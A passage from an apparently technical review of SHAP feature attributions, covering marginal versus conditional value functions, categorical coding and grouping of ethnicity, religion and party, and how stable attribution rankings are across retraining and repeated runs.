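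The third experiment used gene activity measurements from patients with a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones because they assigned some credit to genes the Lasso had dropped.

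Marginal attributions also recovered more genes with an Elastic Net than with the Lasso. An Elastic Net is a linear model that tends to spread its weights across correlated features. It took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional attributions took six hours to calculate. For scientific discovery, then, it may be easier to change the model than to change the value function.

The advice is harder to apply to the vaccine study. Alharbi and colleagues wanted to learn about people, which suggests using conditional attribution, but someone auditing their forest for its use of religion would want marginal attribution, at least at first.

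*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) makes a similar distinction with one formula in two settings. In both, the model has two correlated features, but its output depends only on the first. In a court, the features are a previous conviction and race, and the output is the risk of reoffending. A convict who asks whether race affected the score should hear that the model did not use it. In a hospital, the features are a high heart rate and obesity, and the output is the risk of a heart attack. A doctor might want obesity to receive some of the attribution, because losing weight could lower the heart rate.

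The advice in the hospital example is good only if losing weight lowers the heart rate, which correlation alone doesn't establish. The court example is also debatable. If previous convictions are a proxy for race, an attribution of zero for race shows only that the model doesn't use race directly, but the convict may also have wanted to know whether race influenced the output through other variables.

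Michiels and colleagues propose to report both kinds of information by splitting each conditional attribution into a direct effect, from entering the feature's value, and an indirect effect, from what that value implies about features that are still missing. In the first party and religion model, religion's 0.4 is entirely indirect. In the second, party's 0.2 consists of a direct 0.6 and an indirect −0.4, so the split at least shows that opposing effects partly cancel in the total. The direct part is still smaller than the marginal attribution of 1, because it counts only the part of the party score that religion had not already predicted.

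### Why conditional attributions are hard to estimate

Marginal attribution requires only a set of background records to copy values from, while conditional attribution requires the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, for every subset of features.

As the number of known features grows, the data soon runs out of people who match the respondent on all of them, which limits the obvious approach of averaging the model's outputs for those people. Five questions with five possible answers each have 3,125 combinations, so in a survey of 1,000 people many combinations would have nobody in them.

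Sundararajan and Najmi describe an extreme case in which each of a respondent's answers is unique in the data, so any one of them identifies that respondent. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. They report that adding a tiny amount of random noise to the diabetes data would have this effect on all ten features. An analyst can accept near matches instead of exact ones, but the attributions then depend on how near a match has to be.

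A second approach is to assume a shape for the data's distribution. Aas and colleagues tried a normal distribution and a Gaussian copula, which keeps each feature's own distribution and assumes a normal pattern only for the links between features. They compared these with weighting the training records by similarity to the respondent. The weighting worked well with up to about three known features, and the assumed distributions worked better with more, so they combined the two approaches. In their hardest simulation, with ten features and a skewed distribution, the combination cut the average error from 1.18 to 0.20.

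That is a large improvement, but ten continuous features are easier to handle than a survey with 125 possible factors. Many of the most interesting survey answers, such as religion and party, are unordered categories, which Aas and colleagues acknowledge are harder for methods that assume a normal distribution.

The third approach is to train another model. Frye and colleagues propose either a generative model that produces plausible values for the missing features or a model that learns to predict the value function directly from incomplete records. Either model can make errors that end up in the attributions. Sarpong and Commey, in their July 2026 survey, describe how to train and validate such a generative model as a problem that is still open.

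### What TreeSHAP's two modes compute

TreeSHAP's interventional mode computes marginal attributions exactly. Its path-dependent mode follows both branches whenever a test involves a missing feature. Kumar and colleagues count this mode as a conditional method, but it captures only part of the correlation between features, and which part depends on the order of the tests in the tree.

Suppose party and religion are yes-or-no answers, half of the respondents say yes to each, and nine in ten give the same answer to both. A decision tree tests religion first and party second, and outputs 1 only if both answers are yes. Its average output is 0.45. The respondent whose output is being explained answered yes to both.

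If only religion is known, the software follows the "yes" branch, where nine in ten training records also have a "yes" for party, and returns the correct conditional value of 0.9. If only party is known, the software reaches the religion test first, gives each branch half the weight, and returns 0.5. The correct conditional value is again 0.9, but the software weighted the branches by how common each religion answer is in the whole training set instead of among people with the respondent's party.

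| Method | Religion | Party |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal attribution | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Conditional attribution | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 0.475 | 0.075 |

The model and both value functions treat the two answers identically, but path-dependent TreeSHAP gives religion more than six times as much credit as party, only because the tree tests religion first. The trees in a forest test features in different orders, which should reduce some of this imbalance. But trees tend to test the most predictive features early, so a bias in favour of those features is likely to remain.

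Frye and colleagues found this pattern in a random forest that predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. With only ten yes-or-no features, they could estimate the conditional values directly from the data. TreeSHAP's attributions roughly matched the marginal ones, but were higher for the most predictive drug. In the ten-feature simulation by Aas and colleagues, TreeSHAP had nearly the same average error as Kernel SHAP (1.181 versus 1.182). These tests suggest that analysts shouldn't treat results from TreeSHAP's path-dependent mode as conditional attributions. This mode also assigns zero to any feature that appears in none of the trees, so it could not have revealed the body mass index effect.

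Janzing and colleagues mention in a footnote that SHAP's developers had by then changed its tree explainer in line with the marginal approach. Sarpong and Commey recommend the interventional mode as the default for tabular data, and suggest discussing conditional results where the correlation is structural, such as when one column is calculated from another. Their recommendation rests on the arguments of Janzing and colleagues and of Sundararajan and Najmi, not on new evidence. The interventional mode requires background records, so an analyst who supplies none cannot be using it.

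### Leaving out the implausible records

A compromise is to keep the marginal method but throw away the hybrid records that look unrealistic. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, call their version ManifoldShap. If $Z$ is the region of plausible records, the value function becomes

$$v_Z(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\right]$$

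The analyst fills in the missing features from the whole population as before, uses a second model to estimate which of the hybrid records are plausible, and averages the original model's outputs for those records. Estimating whether a record is plausible should be easier than modelling every conditional distribution.

To test the method, Taufiq and colleagues used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that depended only on the first. They then altered the model to use the second feature as well, but only for implausible records, so its outputs on realistic data stayed the same. For each method, they counted how often the second feature got the larger attribution.

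| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal attribution | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| Conditional attribution | over 30% | over 10% |

The conditional figure for the original model agrees with the formula for two jointly normal features, which gives 32% at this correlation. ManifoldShap did much better than conditional attribution on the original model and much better than marginal attribution on the altered one, but was not perfect on either.

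Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that discarding hybrids restores some of the link between known and missing features, so an unused feature can again receive credit. A larger plausible region brings the results closer to marginal attribution but makes them more sensitive to the model's behaviour on strange records. The analyst has to choose the size of the region, which adds another setting that can change the attributions.

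### What authors should disclose

In their survey, Sarpong and Commey propose their own checklist of ten things a study should report if it uses attributions. No journal or professional body has to follow it.

| Item | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| R1 | The model, its training data, and the exact output explained, such as a probability or a log-odds |
| R2 | What counts as one feature, any grouping, and any rescaling or removal of signs before display |
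| R3 | The reference record or background data |
| R4 | The value function |
| R5 | How the software chose or sampled the subsets of features |
| R6 | Which axioms the method satisfies |
| R7 | The number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty of the estimates |
| R8 | Whether the attributions change when the analyst scrambles the model or its training data |
| R9 | One measure of how faithful the attributions are to the model, and one of how stable they are |
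| R10 | The known weaknesses of the method that apply to the case |

R3 and R4 matter most when features are correlated. Sarpong and Commey write that a study that reports a Shapley value without its value function "has reported an underdetermined quantity". The ranking in the vaccine study is underdetermined by that standard.

The checklist includes an example answer for a credit-risk model with 14 features, explained with interventional TreeSHAP and 1,000 background records. Under R10, the answer reports a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio, and warns that marginal attribution understates their joint effect. This isn't true in general. In the party and religion model with weights (1, −1), marginal attribution gave each feature five times as much as conditional attribution did, but both methods gave the pair the same total.

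Under R10, a study that applies marginal attribution to correlated features should also acknowledge the problem. The ten items don't explicitly include reporting the correlations, although a reader would need them to judge how much the choice of value function could have changed a ranking.

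## How does the coding and grouping of ethnicity, religion and party change their attributions?

Alharbi and colleagues didn't report how closely ethnicity, religion and party were related in their sample, but national surveys give a rough idea. *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)* (Nadeem, 2026) reports that in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,511 American adults, 54% of white adults identified with or leaned toward the Republican Party, compared with 32% of Asian, 29% of Hispanic and 14% of Black adults.

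Religion is also related to party, but mostly among white Americans. According to Pew Research Center's *Religion, partisanship and ideology*, 77% of highly religious white adults favour the Republicans, while 68% of those with little religious involvement favour the Democrats. About three-quarters of Black adults favour the Democrats, whether they are highly religious or have little religious involvement. Once ethnicity is known, a conditional attribution can therefore shift much more credit between religion and party for a white respondent than for a Black one.

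### Measuring the association

An ordinary correlation requires values with a meaningful order, which ethnicity and religion don't have. Cramér's V is a common alternative for categorical variables. It is 0 if two variables are unrelated and 1 if they are as closely related as their table of counts allows.

The table below combines Nadeem's percentages with ethnic group sizes from a survey of 40,000 adults by PRRI (2026), a research institute that studies religion and politics. The table covers 1,000 people who favour one of the two parties. The numbers in brackets are what we would expect if ethnicity and party were unrelated.

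| | Republican | Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| White | 380 (312) | 274 (342) |
| Black | 19 (56) | 99 (62) |
| Hispanic | 56 (79) | 110 (87) |
| Asian | 22 (30) | 40 (32) |

If $O$ is the observed number in a cell and $E$ the expected one, then for a table of $n$ people with $r$ rows and $c$ columns,

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \times \min(r-1,\,c-1)}}$$

Here $\chi^2$ is about 92, so $V = \sqrt{92/1000} \approx 0.30$. When one variable has only two categories, $V^2$ is the share of that variable's variation that the other accounts for. Ethnicity therefore accounts for about 9% of the variation in party.

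The result depends on how the analyst codes the answers. The same calculation on the published percentages gives:

| Variables | Coding | V |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity and party | Two parties, including leaners | 0.30 |
| Ethnicity and party | As above, plus people who lean to neither | 0.22 |
| Religion and party | Republicans and Democrats only | 0.45 |
| Religion and party | As above, plus independents and others | 0.23 |
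| Ethnicity and religion | Christian, other religion or none | 0.20 |

The two figures for religion and party use PRRI's four broad groups: white Christians, Christians of colour, members of other religions and the unaffiliated. The first two groups are defined partly by ethnicity, so some of the 0.45 is an association between ethnicity and party. A survey that used the single category "Protestant" would lose much of that association. In PRRI's data, 66% of white evangelical Protestants are Republicans, compared with 7% of Black Protestants.

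All of these associations are much weaker than the 0.8 correlation in the party and religion example, but they are still well above 0.05, the level at which Aas and colleagues found that the choice of value function began to matter.

### What a single answer can reveal

Cramér's V is an average over everyone, so it can be low even if one rare answer almost reveals a person's ethnicity. Sharma (2026) proposes measuring a feature's "proxy capacity" by its most revealing value instead, in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Sharma works for a lending company, and lenders have to check their inputs for proxies.

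For each value of a feature, the test calculates the share of people with that value who belong to the protected group. It flags the feature if the largest of these shares reaches a threshold $T$. A fixed threshold would treat groups unequally, because a small group has much further to go to reach, say, 95%. Sharma instead fixes the strength of evidence $B$, which is how many times as common the value must be among members as among non-members. If the group makes up a share $\pi$ of the population, then

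$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

One simulation used a yes-or-no feature that was "yes" for 1% of people. At the strongest setting, about 92% of those people belonged to a group that made up 20% of the population, but Cramér's V between the feature and group membership was only 0.19.

In the PRRI survey, Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders are 6% of adults but 90% of Hindus, so being Hindu is roughly 140 times as common among them as among everyone else. With Sharma's illustrative value of $B = 19$, the threshold for this group is 55%, so the test would flag religion. If a survey coded Hindus as "other religion", they would fall in a category that is only 29% Asian American or Pacific Islander, and the test would not flag it. Party is a much weaker indicator of ethnicity, since favouring the Republicans is only about 2.2 times as common among white adults as among the other three groups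 in the table.

The test examines one feature at a time, so it can miss what features reveal in combination. White Catholics outnumber Hispanic Catholics in the PRRI survey, at 12% and 8% of all adults. But Hispanic Catholics are more likely to be Democrats, and the percentages imply that they slightly outnumber white Catholics among Catholic Democrats. A model can therefore infer more about ethnicity from religion and party together than from either alone.

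### One question, several columns

One-hot coding turns an ethnicity question with four possible answers into four columns, exactly one of which is 1 for each person. SHAP treats each column as a separate feature unless the analyst groups them.

Under marginal attribution, one-hot coding creates impossible people. The software might copy the Asian column from an Asian respondent and the Black column from a Black person in the background data, making the hybrid both. If it copies them the other way round, the hybrid has no ethnicity. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, describes the same problem in LIME, another explanation method, which can generate people with two occupations or none. In Patel's census data, one-hot coding turned 12 features into 106 columns.

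Conditional attribution avoids combinations of feature values that no real person could have, but it can still treat one fact as several separate features. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical model with separate columns for smokers and non-smokers. An explanation might attribute a patient's low risk both to being a non-smoker and to not being a smoker.

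Analysts often add up the attributions of a variable's columns to get its total, but this total can be wrong. Suppose half of the respondents belong to a certain religion, half distrust the government, and the two are unrelated. A model outputs 1 for members of the religion who distrust the government and 0 for everyone else, so its average output is 0.25. If religion is a single feature, religion and distrust each get an attribution of 0.375 for a respondent with an output of 1.

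Now suppose the data have a "member" column and a "non-member" column, and the model requires a 1 in the first and a 0 in the second. Its output is the same as before for every real person.

| Coding and method | Religion, total | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, either value function | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Two columns, conditional attribution | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| Two columns, marginal attribution | 0.417 | 0.333 |

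Distrust adds 0.50 if the respondent's religion is already known and 0.25 if it isn't. Under the conditional value function, either column reveals the religion, so distrust comes after the religion is known in two-thirds of the orders, instead of half with a single column. Under the marginal value function, knowing only one column doesn't raise the expected output, because the other column's value may come from someone of a different religion. Distrust then adds 0.50 only if it comes after both columns, which happens in a third of the orders.

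Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) prove in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* that the conditional attribution of a categorical variable equals that of its columns treated as a single player. This generally differs from the sum of the columns' separate attributions, and in their simulated example the sum often had the wrong sign. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up the columns' attributions a "common misconception" in the marginal case too.

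The error also affects rankings on real data. In *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) trained a random forest on four categorical features from a US census extract, including race and education. For 10% of the 5,000 people they examined, adding up the attributions of each variable's columns ranked the features differently from treating each variable as one player.

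If an analyst doesn't combine a variable's columns, the variable can drop out of a summary plot because its attribution is spread over several rows. If Alharbi and colleagues left the columns separate in their plot, a low rank for one religion would be weak evidence of how religion ranks as a whole.

### Asking about the same thing twice

Ordered answers need only one column each, but a survey can also split a theme across columns by asking several questions about it. This has the same effect as the copied religion column in Kumar and colleagues' objection. Suppose ethnicity and religion are fully redundant, so that either one determines the other and the model's output. Conditional attribution then gives each half the credit, because whichever comes first in an ordering gets all of it.

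If the survey asks about religion in two equally redundant questions, there are three players, and each comes first in a third of the orderings. Ethnicity's share of the attribution drops to 1/3, and religion's total share rises to 2/3. With ten religion questions, ethnicity would get 1/11 and religion 10/11.

Marginal attribution depends on which columns the model uses, so it follows no such rule. But each split in a random forest usually considers a random selection of columns, so a theme with more columns has more chances to be used. A forest trained on the longer survey would probably give religion more marginal attribution as well.

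Real survey answers are only partly redundant, which limits the effect. In the earlier linear model that uses party but not religion, lowering the correlation from 0.8 to 0.3 would give religion a total conditional attribution of 0.15 with one question about it, 0.20 with two, and about 0.27 with ten. The total cannot exceed 0.30. Near-duplicates, such as several questions about trust in the same vaccine, are closer to the fully redundant case.

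In a survey with 125 possible factors, the number of questions per theme partly reflects the researchers' interests. A theme with many overlapping questions tends to gain credit in total, but each question gets a smaller share and may rank lower. A ranking of single questions, like the one in the vaccine study, can therefore make such a theme look less important than it is. Several overlapping questions about the vaccine still reached the top of that ranking, so the theme as a whole must affect the forest's predictions even more than any one row in the plot would indicate.

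### Treating a group as one player

The usual remedy for both problems is to treat a group of columns as a single player. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the ordinary Shapley formula to groups instead of individual features, so all the features in a group become known together. This restores religion's attribution to 0.375 in the one-hot example, under either value function, and ethnicity's to 1/2 in the split-theme example, however many religion questions there are.

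Grouping also saves a great deal of computation, because four groups have only 16 subsets, while 125 features have more than $10^{37}$. Jullum and colleagues prove that adding up the separate attributions gives the same answer as grouping if the groups are independent of one another and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. They acknowledge that real data and models rarely meet these conditions.

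Grouping features loses detail. Jullum and colleagues applied their method to a model of car insurance claims, sorting its 23 features into personal information, driving record and details of the car. For a single mother of four, personal information raised the predicted risk the most. They explained this by her long drive to work and her two children who drive, but the group also included her income, gender and marital status, and a single attribution for the group cannot separate the effects of these features. The "culture" group in the vaccine study has the same limitation.

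Owen values keep some of this detail by dividing each group's attribution among its members. They average only over orders in which each group's members are added consecutively. If ethnicity is one group and the two redundant religion questions are another, ethnicity gets 1/2 and each religion question gets 1/4. Under the marginal value function, dividing a one-hot group's attribution can still involve impossible people, but these don't affect the group's total.

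For one-hot columns, it's obvious which ones belong together. For ethnicity, religion and party, the choice can decide the result. Suppose all three are fully redundant and the analyst computes Owen values under the conditional value function:

| Grouping | Ethnicity | Religion | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ethnicity with religion | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Religion with party | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

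Both groupings are defensible, but ethnicity's attribution is twice as large under one as under the other. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by meaning or by how strongly they depend on one another. They say there is "no gold standard" and recommend trying several groupings. In an audit, it would be safer to choose the groupings before computing any attributions and to report all of them, since otherwise the analyst could pick the one with the most convenient result. Tabular-PGM's composite features in the vaccine study required the same kind of choice.

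### Merging categories and rounding ages

Analysts can also change attributions by recording an answer in less detail. Hwang and colleagues tested this on 2018 census survey data from Virginia, using one model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and another that predicted whether they had public health insurance.

In one set of tests, researchers sorted ages into ranges and trained a new income model for each set of ranges. For some people, age moved as many as 20 places in the attribution ranking. The income data had only eight features, so the ranking must have counted one-hot columns separately, which makes the shift seem larger than it is. Among people for whom age had been the most important feature, it often fell three to five places.

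In another set, Hwang and colleagues trained the model on the original data and changed only the records they gave to SHAP. When they merged white and Black people into one category, the attribution of race in the insurance model fell almost to zero. For 98% of people, the attributions still added up to the model's original decision, so an auditor who checked only this would see nothing wrong. They warn that a company could merge categories this way to hide its model's use of race from an auditor who receives data the company has already processed.

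They measured the importance of race by summing the attributions of its one-hot columns, so their starting figures may contain the error that Amoukou and colleagues describe, but that error seems unlikely to explain a fall almost to zero.

Patel ran a similar test with a random forest and 120 people from an older census dataset, leaving the forest unchanged and rounding ages to the midpoints of three, five or ten ranges. Age's attribution typically changed by 2.4 to 59 times as much as it did when Patel reran Kernel SHAP with different random numbers. The rankings hardly changed, and the top three features typically stayed the same. Patel ranked 12 whole features instead of one-hot columns, which may be one reason the rankings were steadier than in the tests by Hwang and colleagues.

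Patel also proves that rounding the ages in this way is equivalent to running Kernel SHAP on a different person, one with the rounded age, using background data whose ages are also rounded. The new attributions are correct for that person, but they no longer explain the decision about the original one. An auditor can avoid this by requesting the records in the form the model receives when it makes real decisions.

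This precaution wouldn't help if the company had merged the categories before training, because the model would then be different. The model was also retrained in the tests where age moved by up to 20 places, so some of that movement may have come from the retraining instead of the new age ranges.

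## Does the ranking survive retraining and recomputation?

Retraining a model on the same data, coded the same way, can change its SHAP ranking, and so can rerunning SHAP on the same model. These changes have different causes, and an auditor should respond to them differently.

In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must by law tell the applicant the principal reasons. Suppose a lender takes them from SHAP, and one applicant's notice cites low income because it has the largest attribution, ahead of a high debt-to-income ratio. If the debt ratio comes first after the lender retrains the model, the new model may use the two features differently. But if the order changes when the lender reruns SHAP on the same model, the change can only have come from the SHAP calculation.

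### Many equally good models

Model multiplicity means that many equally accurate models use the features differently. It is common when features are correlated. If income and the debt ratio carry nearly the same information, a training algorithm can use either, and which one it uses may depend on the random seed, the number that initializes the software's random number generator.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have all of these properties:

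- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a larger global attribution than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

To prove this, suppose training can produce one model that gives income the larger attribution and another that gives it to the debt ratio. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. Since the ranking is stable, it also applies to the second model. But a ranking faithful to that model must put the debt ratio first, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking starts with the debt ratio.

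The only assumption is that training can produce models that rank the pair in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues argue that this holds whenever the two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their columns wouldn't change the statistical pattern of the data. Swapping the roles of the two columns in any model gives an equally accurate model with the two attributions reversed, and a training procedure with no built-in preference for either column is as likely to produce one model as the other. The procedure must also involve some randomness. When they switched off random sampling in XGBoost, all 50 of their models ranked the features identically.

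Correlated features are interchangeable only if they also matter about equally. In a breast-cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and swapped ranks in only 2%.

The researchers used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to verify 305 theorems and lemmas in their framework. The impossibility theorem needs only the assumption about opposite orders, but other results rest on up to 16 axioms, some of which are idealised descriptions of how boosted trees choose features. Lean confirms that the results follow from the axioms, but only experiments can show whether real software behaves as the axioms describe.

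The theorem is correct, but it nearly restates its assumption. If two models disagree, one fixed ranking obviously can't match both, as the researchers acknowledge in an appendix. How often models disagree, and by how much, matters more to an auditor.

### How often does the order change?

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets and examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair, more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

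They describe 68% as a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to catch most pairs that are right at the threshold. But a single pair is enough for a dataset to count as unstable, and datasets with many features have many pairs. They calculate that a pair on which only 5% of models would disagree has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable, so among 100 such pairs, about seven or eight would be wrongly flagged. The survey also counts pairs of features that the models barely use, whose order few auditors would care about. It is therefore weak evidence about how often the top of a ranking changes.

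A simulation gives a better idea of when retraining changes the ranking. The outcome depended on two correlated features, and the researchers varied the correlation and the gap between the features' true effects. The table shows how often two retrained models ranked the features in different orders. Random ordering would give 50%.

| Correlation | No gap | Gap 0.1 | Gap 0.2 | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
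| 0.50 | 50% | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 53% | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 52% | 44% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

The associations between ethnicity, religion and party in national surveys, measured by Cramér's V, were 0.45 or lower. Cramér's V isn't the same as a correlation, but the table suggests that these three would often swap ranks only if their effects were nearly equal. Near-duplicate questions are more likely to swap ranks.

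The row for a correlation of 0.90 is doubtful. A second table in the same paper covers that correlation in more detail, and shows no changes of order at a gap of 0.2, where the first table has 48%. The tables also conflict at gaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the paper doesn't explain why. The percentages in the first table fit 20 models per cell, in which case 48% means that 7 models disagreed with the other 13. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between that and zero, so the two simulations probably differed in some way that the paper doesn't mention. In both tables, features with equal effects change places about half the time.

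The researchers also conclude that switching to conditional attribution doesn't solve the problem. They prove that the order can still change if the two features have equal effects and the same position in the causal structure. However, their experiment on this point didn't test conditional attribution, because it used the SHAP software's interventional mode, which computes marginal attributions. Their warning that this mode doesn't exactly implement conditional SHAP understates the problem.

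Conditional attribution should at least make the changes from retraining smaller. In the linear model of party and religion, take a respondent who scores 1 on both. The gap between the two marginal attributions is $b_1 - b_2$, and the gap between the conditional ones is $(1-r)(b_1-b_2)$. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and retraining changes the weights from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6). The marginal attributions change from (0.60, 0.40) to (0.40, 0.60), while the conditional ones change only from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51). The order reverses either way, but the conditional gap is 0.02 instead of 0.20, so a reader would be less likely to treat the reversal as important.

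### Boosted trees and random forests

The type of model also affects how unevenly SHAP divides credit among correlated features. A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), examines XGBoost's boosted trees, each of which corrects errors left by earlier trees. If the first tree splits on income, it removes part of the signal that income shares with the debt ratio. Both features become less useful to later trees, but income keeps a slight advantage because it is already in use. Over many trees, credit builds up on whichever feature was used first.

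*The Attribution Impossibility* puts a number on this for an idealised booster with $T$ trees and two features with correlation $r$. The first feature gets $T/(2-r^2)$ of the splits and the other gets $(1-r^2)T/(2-r^2)$. If attributions are proportional to splits, the ratio between them is

$$\frac{\phi_{\text{first}}}{\phi_{\text{other}}} = \frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

This ratio is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 at 0.9, and it grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. It is smaller in real boosters. When Caraker and colleagues counted splits in XGBoost models at a correlation of 0.9, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. One reason it is smaller is that a single split captures only part of a feature's signal.

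Alharbi and colleagues explained a random forest, whose trees train independently. No tree is fitted to another's errors, so an early choice of feature doesn't affect later trees. Two interchangeable features should each get about half of the splits, and the ratio should approach 1 as the number of trees $T$ grows, with deviations of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. The researchers derived this informally and did not check it in Lean or test it on real forests.

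When a forest splits credit almost evenly between two features, say 0.101 and 0.099, retraining can easily reverse their order. Such a change means little because the attributions are so close, whereas a booster might give one feature twice as much credit as the other in one run and reverse them in the next.

Tests on real data suggest that random forests can give fairly stable rankings. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) compares rankings across random seeds on elite football data. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks.

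Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, ran a harder test by changing the split between training and test data as well as the seed. Their models predicted whether shipments of medical supplies went by air or by land and sea. For each pair of retrained models, they divided the number of features in both top-five lists by the number in either. The average was 0.76 for random forests, 0.80 for boosted trees and 0.38 for the baseline neural network. Two lists that share four features score 0.67, so most pairs of forests differed by at most one feature. The forests were no more stable than the boosted trees here, though this wasn't a test of interchangeable features.

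Different types of model agreed much less. The six types were between 83.3% and 86.8% accurate, but the average overlap between their top-five lists was only 0.44. In the vaccine study, XGBoost was almost as accurate as the forest. Retraining the forest with a new seed might have left the top of its ranking mostly intact, but explaining the XGBoost model instead could have produced a noticeably different list.

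### Is an audit of one model a coin flip?

Caraker and colleagues apply their result to audits for proxies. Suppose that postcode tracks race, and that postcode and income are strongly correlated features of about equal importance. An auditor examines one model and flags it if postcode ranks above income. Their theorem implies that the probability of a flag is one half, apart from a small approximation error. Two auditors who examine separately trained models would reach opposite conclusions half the time.

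This holds only for auditors who compare the two features with each other. Suppose one model gives postcode 0.30 and income 0.25, and a retrained model swaps the two values. An auditor who flags any model that gives a proxy an attribution above 0.20 would flag both.

The requirement of equal importance also excludes many correlated pairs. In a dataset of 32,581 real loans, the researchers found no pairs that changed places in the ranking, although three had correlations of 0.5 or more. Their abstract calls proxy audits based on SHAP "provably unreliable under collinearity", a description that omits this requirement.

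The theorem also has little bearing on an audit of one deployed model. If that model relies on postcode and a retrained version relies on income, two audits with opposite conclusions can both be right. The paper states that its theorem describes the set of possible models and that a single fixed model can have a reproducible ranking. But its lending example attributes the audit's conclusion to the random seed rather than to the model's reliance on the protected attribute. This is a false contrast, because changing the seed changes the model and may change how much it relies on each feature.

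The variation does matter if the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about more than one model. An audit done in January doesn't cover the model the lender retrains in February. Similarly, anyone who uses a classifier to learn about a population should check whether equally accurate classifiers support the same conclusion.

### Running SHAP twice on the same model

If the ranking changes while the model stays fixed, the cause is usually sampling. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) say there is explanation multiplicity when the same prediction has several valid but substantially different explanations. Retraining can cause this, but they show that it also happens when the model doesn't change.

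The researchers used four datasets and five types of model, including random forests and FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. They ran SHAP five times on each prediction, each time with a new sample of 100 background records, the number commonly used in SHAP's own tutorials. They then compared the explanations from every pair of runs, which gave ten comparisons per prediction.

They measured disagreement in several ways, including the straight-line distance between the two sets of attributions, whether the same features made the top three, and rank-biased overlap, which compares whole rankings and gives more weight to the top. They compared each result with the disagreement expected from a model of random variation.

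Judged by distance, the explanations looked stable, with almost no pairs exceeding the random reference. The rankings were much less stable. These are the results for FT-Transformer, explained with Kernel SHAP and randomly drawn background records:

| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs of runs with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
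| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |

The two measures differ because many attributions are small and close together, so a tiny change in size can reorder them. In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 68% of people had at least two different top features across five runs. A lender that used this set-up for its notices could give many applicants a different main reason just by running it again.

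Hwang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a loan applicant from German Credit, whom they call Alice. The model gives her a 94% probability of being a bad risk. In one run of SHAP, the top three features are loan amount, existing credits and loan duration. In another, they are savings, current account status and credit history. Across five runs, no feature made the top three more than three times. But Alice is an extreme case. For the typical applicant in that dataset, three features made the top three in at least four runs.

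The problem affected both Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP, which averages over a sample of the orders in which features can be added. Drawing more background records usually helped. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, raising the number of records from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all the training records reduced it to almost zero. On German Credit, some disagreement remained even with all the records, because Kernel SHAP sampled at most 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets of the dataset's 16 features.

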